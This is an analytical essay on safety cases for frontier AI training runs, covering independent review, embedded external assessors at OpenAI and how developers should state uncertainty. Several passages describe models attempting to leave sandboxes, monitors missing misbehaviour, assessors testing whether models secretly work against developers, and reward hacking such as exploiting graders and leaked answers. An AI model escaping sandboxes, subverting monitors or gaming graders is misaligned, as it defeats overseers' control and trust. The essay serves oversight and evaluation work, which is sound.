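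In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Sam Altman calls the limits a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Even with an agreed measure, a threshold would only determine when a developer must produce evidence. To decide how much evidence is enough, developers would still have to agree on an acceptable probability of failure.

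## Who checks the evidence

Even when developers have agreed on an acceptable probability of failure, somebody has to judge whether the evidence shows that a particular run meets it. The team that wrote the safety case is badly placed to do this, because it usually wants the run to start. Even an honest team can also overlook a way for the run to go wrong, and it probably won't notice the gap when it rereads its own safety case.

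### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and Britain's Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident, and that the people responsible for it had wasted that opportunity.

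The Nimrod had flown for some 30 years, and most of those involved in its safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left over 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified, yet gave the impression that the task was complete. The defence company QinetiQ, as independent adviser, was supposed to catch such problems, but it signed off the work.

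A developer that had finished five training runs without a serious incident might well take that record as evidence of safety, as the Nimrod's engineers did. QinetiQ was the Nimrod's independent reviewer, and its failure is the more worrying precedent for AI because most proposals for better safety cases involve adding such a reviewer.

Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents, written in-house, and proposed renaming them "risk cases". Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, went further in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that the format itself invites confirmation bias, because engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She wanted them to try to show how the system could be unsafe instead.

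In the invented three-week run, a pilot of 10,000 rollouts contained three attempts to leave the sandbox. An author looking for support would report a rate of 0.03%, while one looking for problems would read those three rollouts closely and ask what they had in common.

### What safety-case researchers reply

Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that bias is a danger but think authors can guard against it. For example, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that authors search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one.

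Feakins and colleagues call a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety", and attribute it to doing safety cases badly. In established practice, the document reflects a longer process in which engineers identify hazards, assess and control them, and set an acceptable level of risk. They argue that safety cases for frontier AI leave out much of this process. Most consider the finished model, but hazards should already have influenced how the developer built it. For example, engineers worried about weapons knowledge might change the training data, and managers might reconsider a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

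Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One published template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but doesn't argue why that evidence supports the claim. They also suggest that the safety of a capable and opaque system depends more on the people around it, whereas other researchers imply that an organisation's culture matters only for the safety of weak systems.

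OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this criticism, because they apply during training and call for developers to repair the data and graders. But Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages of development, because decisions at one stage affect the others. The guidelines cover only RL training, so a reviewer who reads only the safety case for that stage may not learn what access the model will get next.

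Another objection to AI safety cases, from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, is that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. That settles some of the disagreement, but if every failure is blamed on poor execution, it is hard to see what could count against the method. The Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with long experience and written rules, which AI developers lack.

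### Dissent reports and vetoes

To counter confirmation bias, OpenAI's guidelines assign someone other than the safety case's author to write a dissent report, and the team behind the run has to respond. thezvi's outline also calls these reports pre-mortems, after an exercise in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Clymer and colleagues had earlier made a similar suggestion that reviewers consider a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Risk cases could still be a useful addition to safety cases even if they are a poor replacement.

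The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist can each veto a run. Two of them have research to deliver, so only one has the main job of finding reasons to stop. This does no direct harm, since a veto can only stop a run. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't all held at one level of management.

Holding senior leaders accountable in their performance reviews, as the guidelines also require, works better for common failures than for rare ones. A leader who approves runs with a 2% chance of serious harm will look careful 98% of the time, so reviewers have to judge the quality of the decision as well as the outcome. Auditors with access to the underlying evidence could help, provided they also examine approvals that turned out well.

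### Testing the reviewers

A record of vetoes would be some evidence that the reviewers do their job, but it is easy to misread without knowing how many safety cases are flawed. If a fifth of safety cases have a serious flaw, and reviewers who do their job spot 60% of those flaws and veto the run each time, they would veto about 12% of cases and have only an 8% chance of approving 20 in a row. An outsider who initially saw a 20% chance that the reviewers approve everything should raise that to about 76% after 20 straight approvals. But if only one safety case in 20 has a serious flaw, reviewers who do their job would approve 20 in a row more than half the time, and the outsider should raise the estimate only to about 31%.

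A lack of vetoes could also mean that authors fix weak cases before submitting them because they know a veto is possible. An auditor could check this by comparing the first draft with the approved version. If authors regularly weakened claims or added tests after reading the dissent report, the report is influencing the safety cases. It probably has no influence if ten cases in a row were approved without a changed sentence.

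The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant flaws, as with the faulty training tasks. Somebody takes an old safety case, breaks one step (perhaps by substituting test results from an earlier checkpoint) and submits it to reviewers who know that flawed cases are sometimes planted. If the reviewers catch 14 of 20, their true detection rate is probably between 48% and 85%. That range is wide, but much more useful than knowing only that a review took place.

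The public evidence about how OpenAI responds to internal dissent is mixed. In the incident that Frenkel and colleagues describe, two employees warned executives about poor monitoring, and the tests went ahead unchanged. But OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The two decisions were about different things, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many warnings there were in total.

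OpenAI prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns, and since April 2024 they have been able to do so anonymously at any hour. After it fired three safety researchers this autumn, OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The dismissals may still discourage dissent.

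David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has also left the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule. If he is right, requiring a dissent report will help less than OpenAI hopes, because the same culture will shape what the report's author writes and how leaders read it.

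### Four outside assessors

An outside reviewer has less reason than the developer to want the training run to start, but can check only what the company reveals. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo therefore wants assessors to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

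After that incident, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. The visit came to at most 18 person-days on site, while Apollo's later agreement with OpenAI provides for roughly 500.

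OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations. Apollo, METR and Transluce evaluate AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability.

| Assessor | Subject | Extent | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, after redaction |
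| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | One run in the first phase | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, a handful of models | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working with Goodfire's own software | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

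METR's assessment is the most relevant to a frontier RL run. Under the terms thezvi quotes, METR can sample checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from the run, set its own priorities within the agreed access, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The results will come too late to affect most of that run but could inform the safety case for the next one. A second METR assessment would cover the monitors, but it still depends on agreement about its scope.

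Goodfire's work may well make training safer, but it is more like technical help than an independent check. thezvi compares it to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

### Redaction and attestation

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer's METR and Redwood review, in which, according to The Straits Times, the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

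Conversations with staff have stricter rules. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently, for instance from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

OpenAI's refusal to attest to a statement is stronger evidence that the statement is damaging if OpenAI rarely refuses to attest to harmless ones. If it declined half of the damaging statements and a tenth of the harmless ones, a refusal would be five times as likely for a damaging statement as for a harmless one. If it declined half of both, perhaps because its lawyers are cautious, a refusal would not help readers distinguish between them. Apollo could help readers judge by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many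 it received.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce commits to reporting what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

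Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, including the model's raw chain of thought, but it may not publish results about such models. A model in a frontier RL run is still internal, so the public will learn what Transluce thinks of OpenAI's tests on released models but will have to guess whether the same tests work on models in training. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, so outsiders depend on that committee to act on the unpublished ones.

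### Employee-like access

In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of this. They are right about the wording, since Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can, but if an employee who isn't on the approved list gets in touch, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule will probably discourage some of these employees from getting in touch, and they might have noticed a problem that the safety case leaves out.

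Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak is in dispute with OpenAI, and the parent company of Mother Jones, another critic, has sued OpenAI. But their main factual claims about the limits match what the assessors have published.

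OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, instead links the programme to the White House Accord of September, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The agreements plausibly meet that commitment. Even thezvi accepts this, though he finds it telling that the announcement leaves out Altman's pledge. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

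Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI can approve the members of some assessment teams. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle valuable secrets. Rejecting a candidate on security grounds doesn't bias the result, but rejecting one for being a known tough critic would. Outsiders can't tell which reason applied without a record of who was rejected and why.

In early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed over how much of OpenAI's development Apollo could examine. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as covering only part of one model's training. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. He said the assessors had access to the company's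 largest RL run, including its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to judge who is right.

The scope matters because Apollo's four claims concern testing and internal use as well as training. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) holds that a developer must be able to make all four in order to continue safely. A small change to the earlier formula for a clean search shows what a narrow scope costs. If e is the chance that a subversive model would attempt something, d the chance that the searchers would notice, and s the chance that the attempt falls within the part they may examine, then

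$$P(\text{nothing found}\mid\text{subversive}) = 1 - s\,e\,d$$

If e and d are both 0.9 and nothing is off limits (s = 1), a search that finds nothing lowers a 20% probability of subversion to about 4.5%. If an attempt has a one-in-four chance of falling within the permitted part (s = 0.25), the same result lowers the probability only to about 17%. More weeks on site or better tools for reading transcripts would barely help, because even a perfect search of that part would leave the probability at about 16%.

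Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) gives the same warning. Such a report would be more useful than a reassuring one that overlooked the limits on Apollo's access, because it would show which part of the safety case still had no independent support. OpenAI could then decide whether to give outsiders access to that part or defend the claim on its own.

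thezvi raises a different gap, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This would be the easiest thing for an outsider to verify. The Nimrod's safety case had hundreds of pages of technical analysis, but a reviewer needed no expertise in aircraft fires to count the hazards that its authors had left open.

### Shared standards

OpenAI's spokesperson had a point about the lack of standards. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that it is unclear even what makes an evaluation good. Assessors have to examine everything an AI agent did, not just its final answer, in case it took a shortcut. The AI tools that help them do this need testing too. The work is also getting expensive. Evaluating several agents on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits.

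An access standard would set the minimum that any assessor needs. Each assessor now negotiates its own terms, so a developer can offer the most attractive pilot to the least demanding assessor. Transluce will document its working conditions according to AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for the minimum conditions of an evaluation. If other assessors did the same, readers could compare their reports without reconstructing each agreement.

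Standards for evidence would make OpenAI's September call for shared definitions of high quality more concrete. If a developer claims that a model rarely tries to leave its sandbox, a standard might require the developer to report the number of distinct environments tested, an upper bound on the rate of escape attempts, and the share of planted attempts that the monitor caught. Developers could still make weak claims, but they would find it harder to present them as strong.

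Feakins and colleagues warn against turning the arguments in safety cases into hard standards, because a safety case has to change with the system and its surroundings. Fixed rules would also encourage the kind of box-ticking that ruined the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. A standard could avoid much of this by specifying how developers report their evidence and who may inspect it, while letting them argue for safety in whatever way suits the training run.

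According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body for such work by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three companies know the systems better than anyone else, and a standard they all adopted would cover much of frontier AI. But they would be writing the rules for judging their own safety cases, and they would find it convenient to define good evidence as the kind they already have. An early test of the body's independence will be whether its first standards require anything that a founding company doesn't already do.

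## How a developer should state its uncertainty

A new standards body could quickly set rules for how developers word their conclusions. For each claim in a safety case, a reader needs to know how likely the harm is, how confident the developer is in that estimate, what assumptions it depends on, and what finding would make the developer withdraw it. Developers' public statements often cover only one or two of these.

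### Probability and confidence

Suppose two developers each estimate that their monitor misses 10% of misbehaviour. The first planted 20 examples, and its monitor missed 2. The second planted 2,000, and its monitor missed 200. The 95% range for the miss rate is about 3% to 30% for the first monitor and about 9% to 11% for the second. If each developer now plants 20 more examples and its monitor misses 6 of them, the first estimate doubles to 20%, while the second rises only to 10.2%.

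Both developers started with the same probability, but the second had better reason to be confident in it. Confidence here means how well supported an estimate is, and one way to gauge it is to ask how far a plausible new result would move the estimate.

A large sample doesn't always justify high confidence. If the second developer's 2,000 examples look nothing like real misbehaviour, its narrow range is for the wrong quantity. A developer's stated confidence therefore has to account for the chance that its argument is wrong, which can easily be larger than a small calculated risk. Low confidence that harm is unlikely means that the developer doesn't know much either way, not that it believes harm is likely.

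For the invented three-week run, a statement covering all four points could be quite short:

> The chance that a copy of the model reaches a machine outside the cluster during the run is between 0.2% and 4%. We have low confidence in this range, because our red team used a weaker checkpoint than the run will produce. The range assumes that nobody changes the network settings after 28 February. We will withdraw it if any copy touches a decoy outside its sandbox, or if a new checkpoint completes a break-in exercise that checkpoint 12 failed.

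OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European legal requirements, already contains parts of this. It counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as severe harm, so a probability of severe harm refers to a defined event. OpenAI also records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". But the framework's risk process applies to models that OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to models it uses internally, so a frontier RL run could happen without such a record.

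### How climate scientists do it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has to summarise thousands of studies of uneven quality. Since 2010 its authors have followed a common guidance note on uncertainty. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use the two ratings to assign a level of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this, so they have to use judgement and explain it.

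The IPCC rates likelihood on a separate scale from confidence, with a numerical range for each term. When a likelihood term appears without a confidence level, readers can normally assume that confidence is high or very high, so an author who is guessing shouldn't write "very unlikely" without stating a confidence level. The IPCC reserves low-confidence findings for matters of major concern and expects authors to explain why they report them. The risk from a frontier training run is surely a matter of major concern, so a developer with thin evidence should publish its estimate and label it as low confidence.

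In climate science, agreement is persuasive because separate groups have reached similar results with different data and methods. But five colleagues at one developer have read the same briefing and want the same run to start. If the correlation between their judgements is 0.8, they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent reviewers by the earlier formula for effective sample size. A developer judging itself should therefore count agreement only among people who wrote down their estimates separately, including the author of the dissent report and at least one outsider, and it should publish the spread of those estimates.

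Developers also need to adapt the IPCC's evidence rating, because IPCC reports mostly assess published research that other scientists can check, whereas much of a developer's evidence is never shared outside the company. A simple rule would be that a developer may not rate its evidence above "medium" until an outsider has inspected the underlying records.

### How intelligence analysts do it

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets standards for analysis at US intelligence agencies. Its 2015 version also has a likelihood scale, but gives some of the same words different meanings.

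| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About even | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest category | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | 1–5% ("almost no chance" or "remote") |

A risk of 15% is "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. A developer that uses such words has to publish the probability range it means by each one.

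Under ICD 203, analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers tend to merge them. "We have high confidence that an escape is unlikely" can easily sound like a claim that an escape is almost impossible. Analysts should also state the assumptions an argument depends on, explain what follows if those assumptions are wrong, and name indicators that would change the judgement. They should point out when a judgement differs from an earlier one. A developer could adopt most of the directive as it stands.

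However, the scale is too coarse for rare disasters. In the earlier example, a developer that stood to lose 1,000 times what it could gain needed the risk to be below 0.1%. ICD 203 has no term for anything below 1%, and the IPCC would call both 0.9% and 0.01% "exceptionally unlikely", although only the second would meet the limit. A developer needs extra categories below 1%, each covering a factor of ten, such as 0.1–1% and 0.01–0.1%.

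Intelligence analysts also mostly judge other people's conduct and leave the decision to somebody else. The directive tells them to stay independent of political considerations. The nearest equivalent for a developer would be to have estimates made by people who don't report to the person in charge of the run and whose pay doesn't depend on when it starts. A developer can also change what it is forecasting, for instance by adding a network barrier after estimating the chance of an escape. It should publish the estimate both with and without the barrier, so that readers can see how much the barrier lowers the estimated chance of an escape.

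### Listing the defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's work on assurance uses a standard from philosophy, in which a belief is indefeasibly justified if no further true information would overturn its justification. Engineers can't prove that a safety case meets this standard, but after searching hard for reasons it might be wrong (defeaters), they can judge whether the remaining doubts are too small to change the decision.

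Eliminative argumentation, a related method developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, distinguishes three ways to attack an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a record of an agent reaching the internet. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as gaps in the red team's logs. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the red team may have been weaker than the model it stood in for. Developers probably overlook undercutting defeaters most often, because these can exist even when every fact in the document is correct.

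Each defeater should then have a status. For the invented run, part of the list might look like this:

| Defeater | Status | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The filter for address lookups has a gap | Resolved | On 27 February a test program tried 10,000 lookups of outside addresses from inside the sandbox, and all failed |
| A later checkpoint attacks better than the red team did | Open | Nobody has tested a checkpoint after the twelfth |
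| The monitor misses misconduct that several agents divide among themselves | Accepted until 14 March | The Head of Safety signed for it on 26 February, with an estimated addition to the risk of at most 0.1 percentage points |

"Resolved" should mean that somebody has evidence that the defeater doesn't hold, or has changed the system so that it no longer does. Whether a defeater is resolved can depend on how it is worded. In early July, for example, OpenAI repaired only the flaws it knew about in its package service, so it could reasonably have marked "known weaknesses in the package service" as resolved, but not "weaknesses in the package service".

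A defeater is accepted when it may well hold but a named person has estimated how much it adds to the risk and decided to proceed despite it. It is open when no one has made that decision. A team under deadline pressure may be tempted to relabel open defeaters as accepted, so an auditor should check how many changed status in the last few days before a run. The risks from accepted defeaters also add up, so ten at 0.1 percentage points each could add a full point, ten times the limit in the earlier example. If an open defeater could push the risk above the limit on its own, the run should wait.

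A developer may also have to reopen a resolved defeater. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* discusses what happens if an evaluator discovers a setup error three months after a test. A similar error has already occurred at Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations, which traced incidents its customers had disclosed to a single fault in one evaluation scenario. A customer in that position has to find out which of its results came from the faulty setup. The commentary recommends recording which version ran, under what configuration, who approved it and what changed, as engineers do when they track software changes. With these records, a developer could reopen every affected claim the same day.

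thezvi's worry about enumerating risks applies to lists of defeaters too. The September guidelines include a heading on "residual risk completeness", but completeness is hard to check in advance. A developer can check it afterwards by asking, for each incident or near miss, whether the defeater behind it was already on the list. If 6 of the last 8 were, about a quarter of its trouble came from things nobody had listed. With only eight cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 59%, but even the low end is a reason not to treat a list full of "resolved" as proof of safety.

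### "Cannot rule out", "low" and "current learnings"

The wording of three published statements shows how much these details matter.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. A reader could infer that the company thought the probability was too high to ignore, but not whether it was closer to 5% or 95%. The statement was more useful as an explanation for the stricter controls on Astra. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it can't rule out that it has, even without direct evidence, and a precaution of this kind doesn't need a precise probability.

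As a prediction, however, the statement was almost impossible to prove wrong. Even if later tests had placed Astra far below the threshold, OpenAI could still have been right that it couldn't rule out the Critical level in August. Disproving the statement would have required showing that OpenAI's results at the time already ruled out that level.

On 1 September OpenAI replaced the phrase with a statement that it believed Astra met the threshold, a claim that could be proved wrong. Its published evidence included attacks in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Outside experts could try to reproduce those attacks and ask whether they show that Astra can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems", as one version of the threshold requires.

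OpenAI could have made the August statement testable by adding a probability, for instance a 40–80% chance that further tests would confirm the Critical level by 1 September. Even without a number, readers could learn what "cannot rule out" means from a developer's track record. If a developer says it about ten models and three turn out to meet the threshold, readers will know that it means about a 30% chance.

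Anthropic's wording has a different problem, which is that it shows the direction of a change in risk but not its size. In its system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks, the company rated misalignment risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Opus 5.5. That could mean a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 0.1% to 5%.

The two words also don't explain why the rating changed. Opus 5.5 may be more dangerous, or Anthropic may be less sure about it. Anthropic may also have learned from its security incidents that it had been too optimistic about earlier models, in which case Opus 5 deserves a worse rating too. The downgrade is probably sincere, because Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to choose the less flattering word.

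Neither one serious incident nor a year without one would settle whether a "low" risk rating was right. If Anthropic defined "low" as a 0.1–1% chance of a specified harm over the model's period of use, the occurrence of that harm would be strong evidence against the rating, because it would have had at most a 1 in 100 chance of happening if the rating was right. A comparison might be easier to defend than an absolute figure. For example, Anthropic could estimate that the risk from Opus 5.5 is two to five times that from Opus 5, and say whether most of the increase comes from the model or from weaker evidence.

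The September guidelines come with a remark that they reflect OpenAI's "current learnings" and will evolve, which OpenAI expected to happen over the following weeks. The remark applies equally to all the guidelines, although the evidence for them differs. An experiment supports keeping graders away from the chain of thought, while the guideline on the dissent report rests on practice in other fields. OpenAI also calls the guidelines "best practices", which is a stronger claim than "current learnings" and needs a comparison with other practices.

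No evidence could show that "current learnings" was wrong, because if a guideline failed, the failure would become part of the next set of learnings. OpenAI could make the remark useful by numbering each version of the guidelines and recording which finding led to each change. Readers could then see whether OpenAI had changed the guidelines because of evidence or for convenience.

A more recent statement has the same weakness. In November, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The statement is honest, but it would be true whether alignment prevented 10% or 99% of harmful actions, and those two cases require very different sandboxes.

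### Numbers and words

People can agree on a verbal estimate while meaning very different probabilities. In 1951, the team of Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national estimates, wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant a probability of about 65%. His colleagues had all agreed to the sentence, but when he asked what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Senior leaders who all approve "low risk" could easily differ as much.

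Readers can also misinterpret probability terms. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people who read sentences from the IPCC's reports tended to interpret the extreme terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the word.

The other advantage of numbers is that people can score them. A common measure is the Brier score,

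$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

where fᵢ is the forecast probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If a developer makes ten predictions at 90% and nine come true, it scores 0.09. If only six come true, it scores 0.33 and would have done better by claiming to know nothing.

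Scoring forecasts works badly for the rare disasters that matter most. Suppose one developer puts the chance of serious harm at 0.1% per run and another puts it at 1%. After 20 runs without harm, the evidence favours the first estimate by a factor of only 1.2. A developer should therefore also make predictions that it can check within weeks, such as whether a second red team will find a new vulnerability or whether the rate of escape attempts will stay below 8 in 10,000. A bad record on these predictions would be a strong reason to doubt its estimate for a disaster, though a good record wouldn't prove that estimate right.

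One objection to stating uncertainty as a number is that it can suggest precision that nobody has. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, but didn't give the number of requests in the text. If there were 200, the 95% range would be about 87% to 95%. If there were 2,000, it would be about 90% to 93%. Both ranges assume that the requests were independent and resembled what real attackers try, and reporting the result to a decimal place is not evidence of either. An estimate of 0.5% for a whole training run would rest on far less evidence, yet people would repeat it without the reasoning.

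Where data are thin, the best compromise is a range with stated grounds. "Between 0.01% and 1%, because the red team found nothing but was weaker than the final checkpoint" is easier to challenge than "low" or "0.1%". The developer can add a word such as "low" beside the range for convenience. It should also state how often it expects such ranges to contain the true value, so that outsiders can check this for quantities that somebody eventually measures.

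The strongest objection is that the ends of the range may be guesses too. Writing expert judgement as two numbers doesn't turn it into data, and readers can pick whichever end of a range from 0.01% to 1% suits them. With the 0.1% limit in the earlier example, a reader could easily justify the run by citing the lower end or reject it by citing the upper end.

Averaging the risk over the range partly answers this. If each factor of ten in the range is equally probable, the median risk is 0.1%, which seems just about acceptable. But the break-even rule needs the average risk, which is about 0.21% because the upper end of the range contributes much more to it than the lower end. A developer that takes its own range seriously would therefore not start the run. Another expert could spread the probability differently and get another average, so the result still depends on judgement, but the calculation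 shows where that judgement is made, which a word like "low" would have hidden.

There is also some evidence that numerical estimates based on judgement contain information. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues studied several hundred thousand forecasts about world politics and found that rounding them to a few verbal categories made them less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. However, most of the questions had answers within months, and few concerned events as rare as a disaster with a 0.1% chance of happening.

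### One guideline rewritten

The September guideline on repairing faulty training environments can serve as an example. The published support for it received the grade "experiment, but only on the danger", mainly because of Qi and colleagues' study of Hacker-Opus.

The scope of the claim is hard to set. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts Hacker-Opus with a 2025 experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also became malicious in unrelated conversations. Hacker-Opus refused to help ordinary users with a terrorist plot, but researchers could get it to comply by telling it that its work would be graded and making the grader visible. The claim should therefore cover any task that the model believes a grader will score, whatever the subject.

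Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026) notes that the researchers designed the study to investigate this behaviour, so it doesn't show that agents in normal use look for ways to cheat. Whether ordinary training data pose a similar danger depends partly on how common exploitable tasks are. Buntz's *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (2026) describes an automated agent that scored 100% on six of eight well-known tests without solving any task. Those were tests rather than training sets, but developers build both in similar ways.

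*RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that two-thirds of the training environments Xiaomi released leaked answers through their Git logs, the records of past changes to the code, so a model could find the answer there instead of working it out. CMLKevin and Sun plan to audit environments for Chinese laboratories, so they have an interest in the problem being large, but anyone with the released environments can check the figure.

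In the entry below, the test results, dates and probabilities are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Repairing exploitable environments before the run makes the model less likely to cheat, and less likely to take unauthorised actions in tasks it believes a grader will score |
| Scope | The 50,000 software-repair tasks in the March run. The claim doesn't cover ungraded conversations, internal use or release |
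| Probability | 90–99% that repair reduces cheating, and 60–90% that it reduces unauthorised actions |
| Confidence | Medium for cheating, low for unauthorised actions |
| Assumption | Planted flaws are about as hard to find as real ones |
| Evidence | Qi and colleagues' experiment. In our own test, reviewers caught 90 of 100 planted flaws and repaired 900 real ones, so about 50 to 190 exploitable tasks remain |
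| Grade | Experiment, but only on the danger |
| Gaps | No trial has compared repaired with unrepaired data. Nobody knows how the danger grows with the share of exploitable tasks |
| Defeaters | *Open:* later checkpoints find exploits that the reviewers missed. *Open:* Hacker-Opus became dangerous because of its longer training, not because of the cheating. *Accepted:* the review agent may share blind spots with the model. *Resolved:* repairs may have created new flaws, but engineers retested all 900 tasks and found none |
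| Review date | 8 March, or earlier if a new checkpoint completes a break-in exercise that checkpoint 12 failed |
| What would change it | If a random sample of 1,000 reviewed tasks contains 10 or more exploitable ones, we pause the run and repeat the review. If small models trained on repaired data cheat as often as others, we withdraw the claim |

The estimate of remaining tasks comes from the planted flaws. If reviewers catch 90% of flaws and have found 900 real ones, there were probably about 1,000 real flaws, so about 100 remain. With only 100 planted flaws, the true catch rate could be from about 83% to 94%, which gives the range of 50 to 190 remaining tasks. At 40 attempts per task, between 2,000 and 7,600 of the run's two million rollouts would involve an exploitable task.

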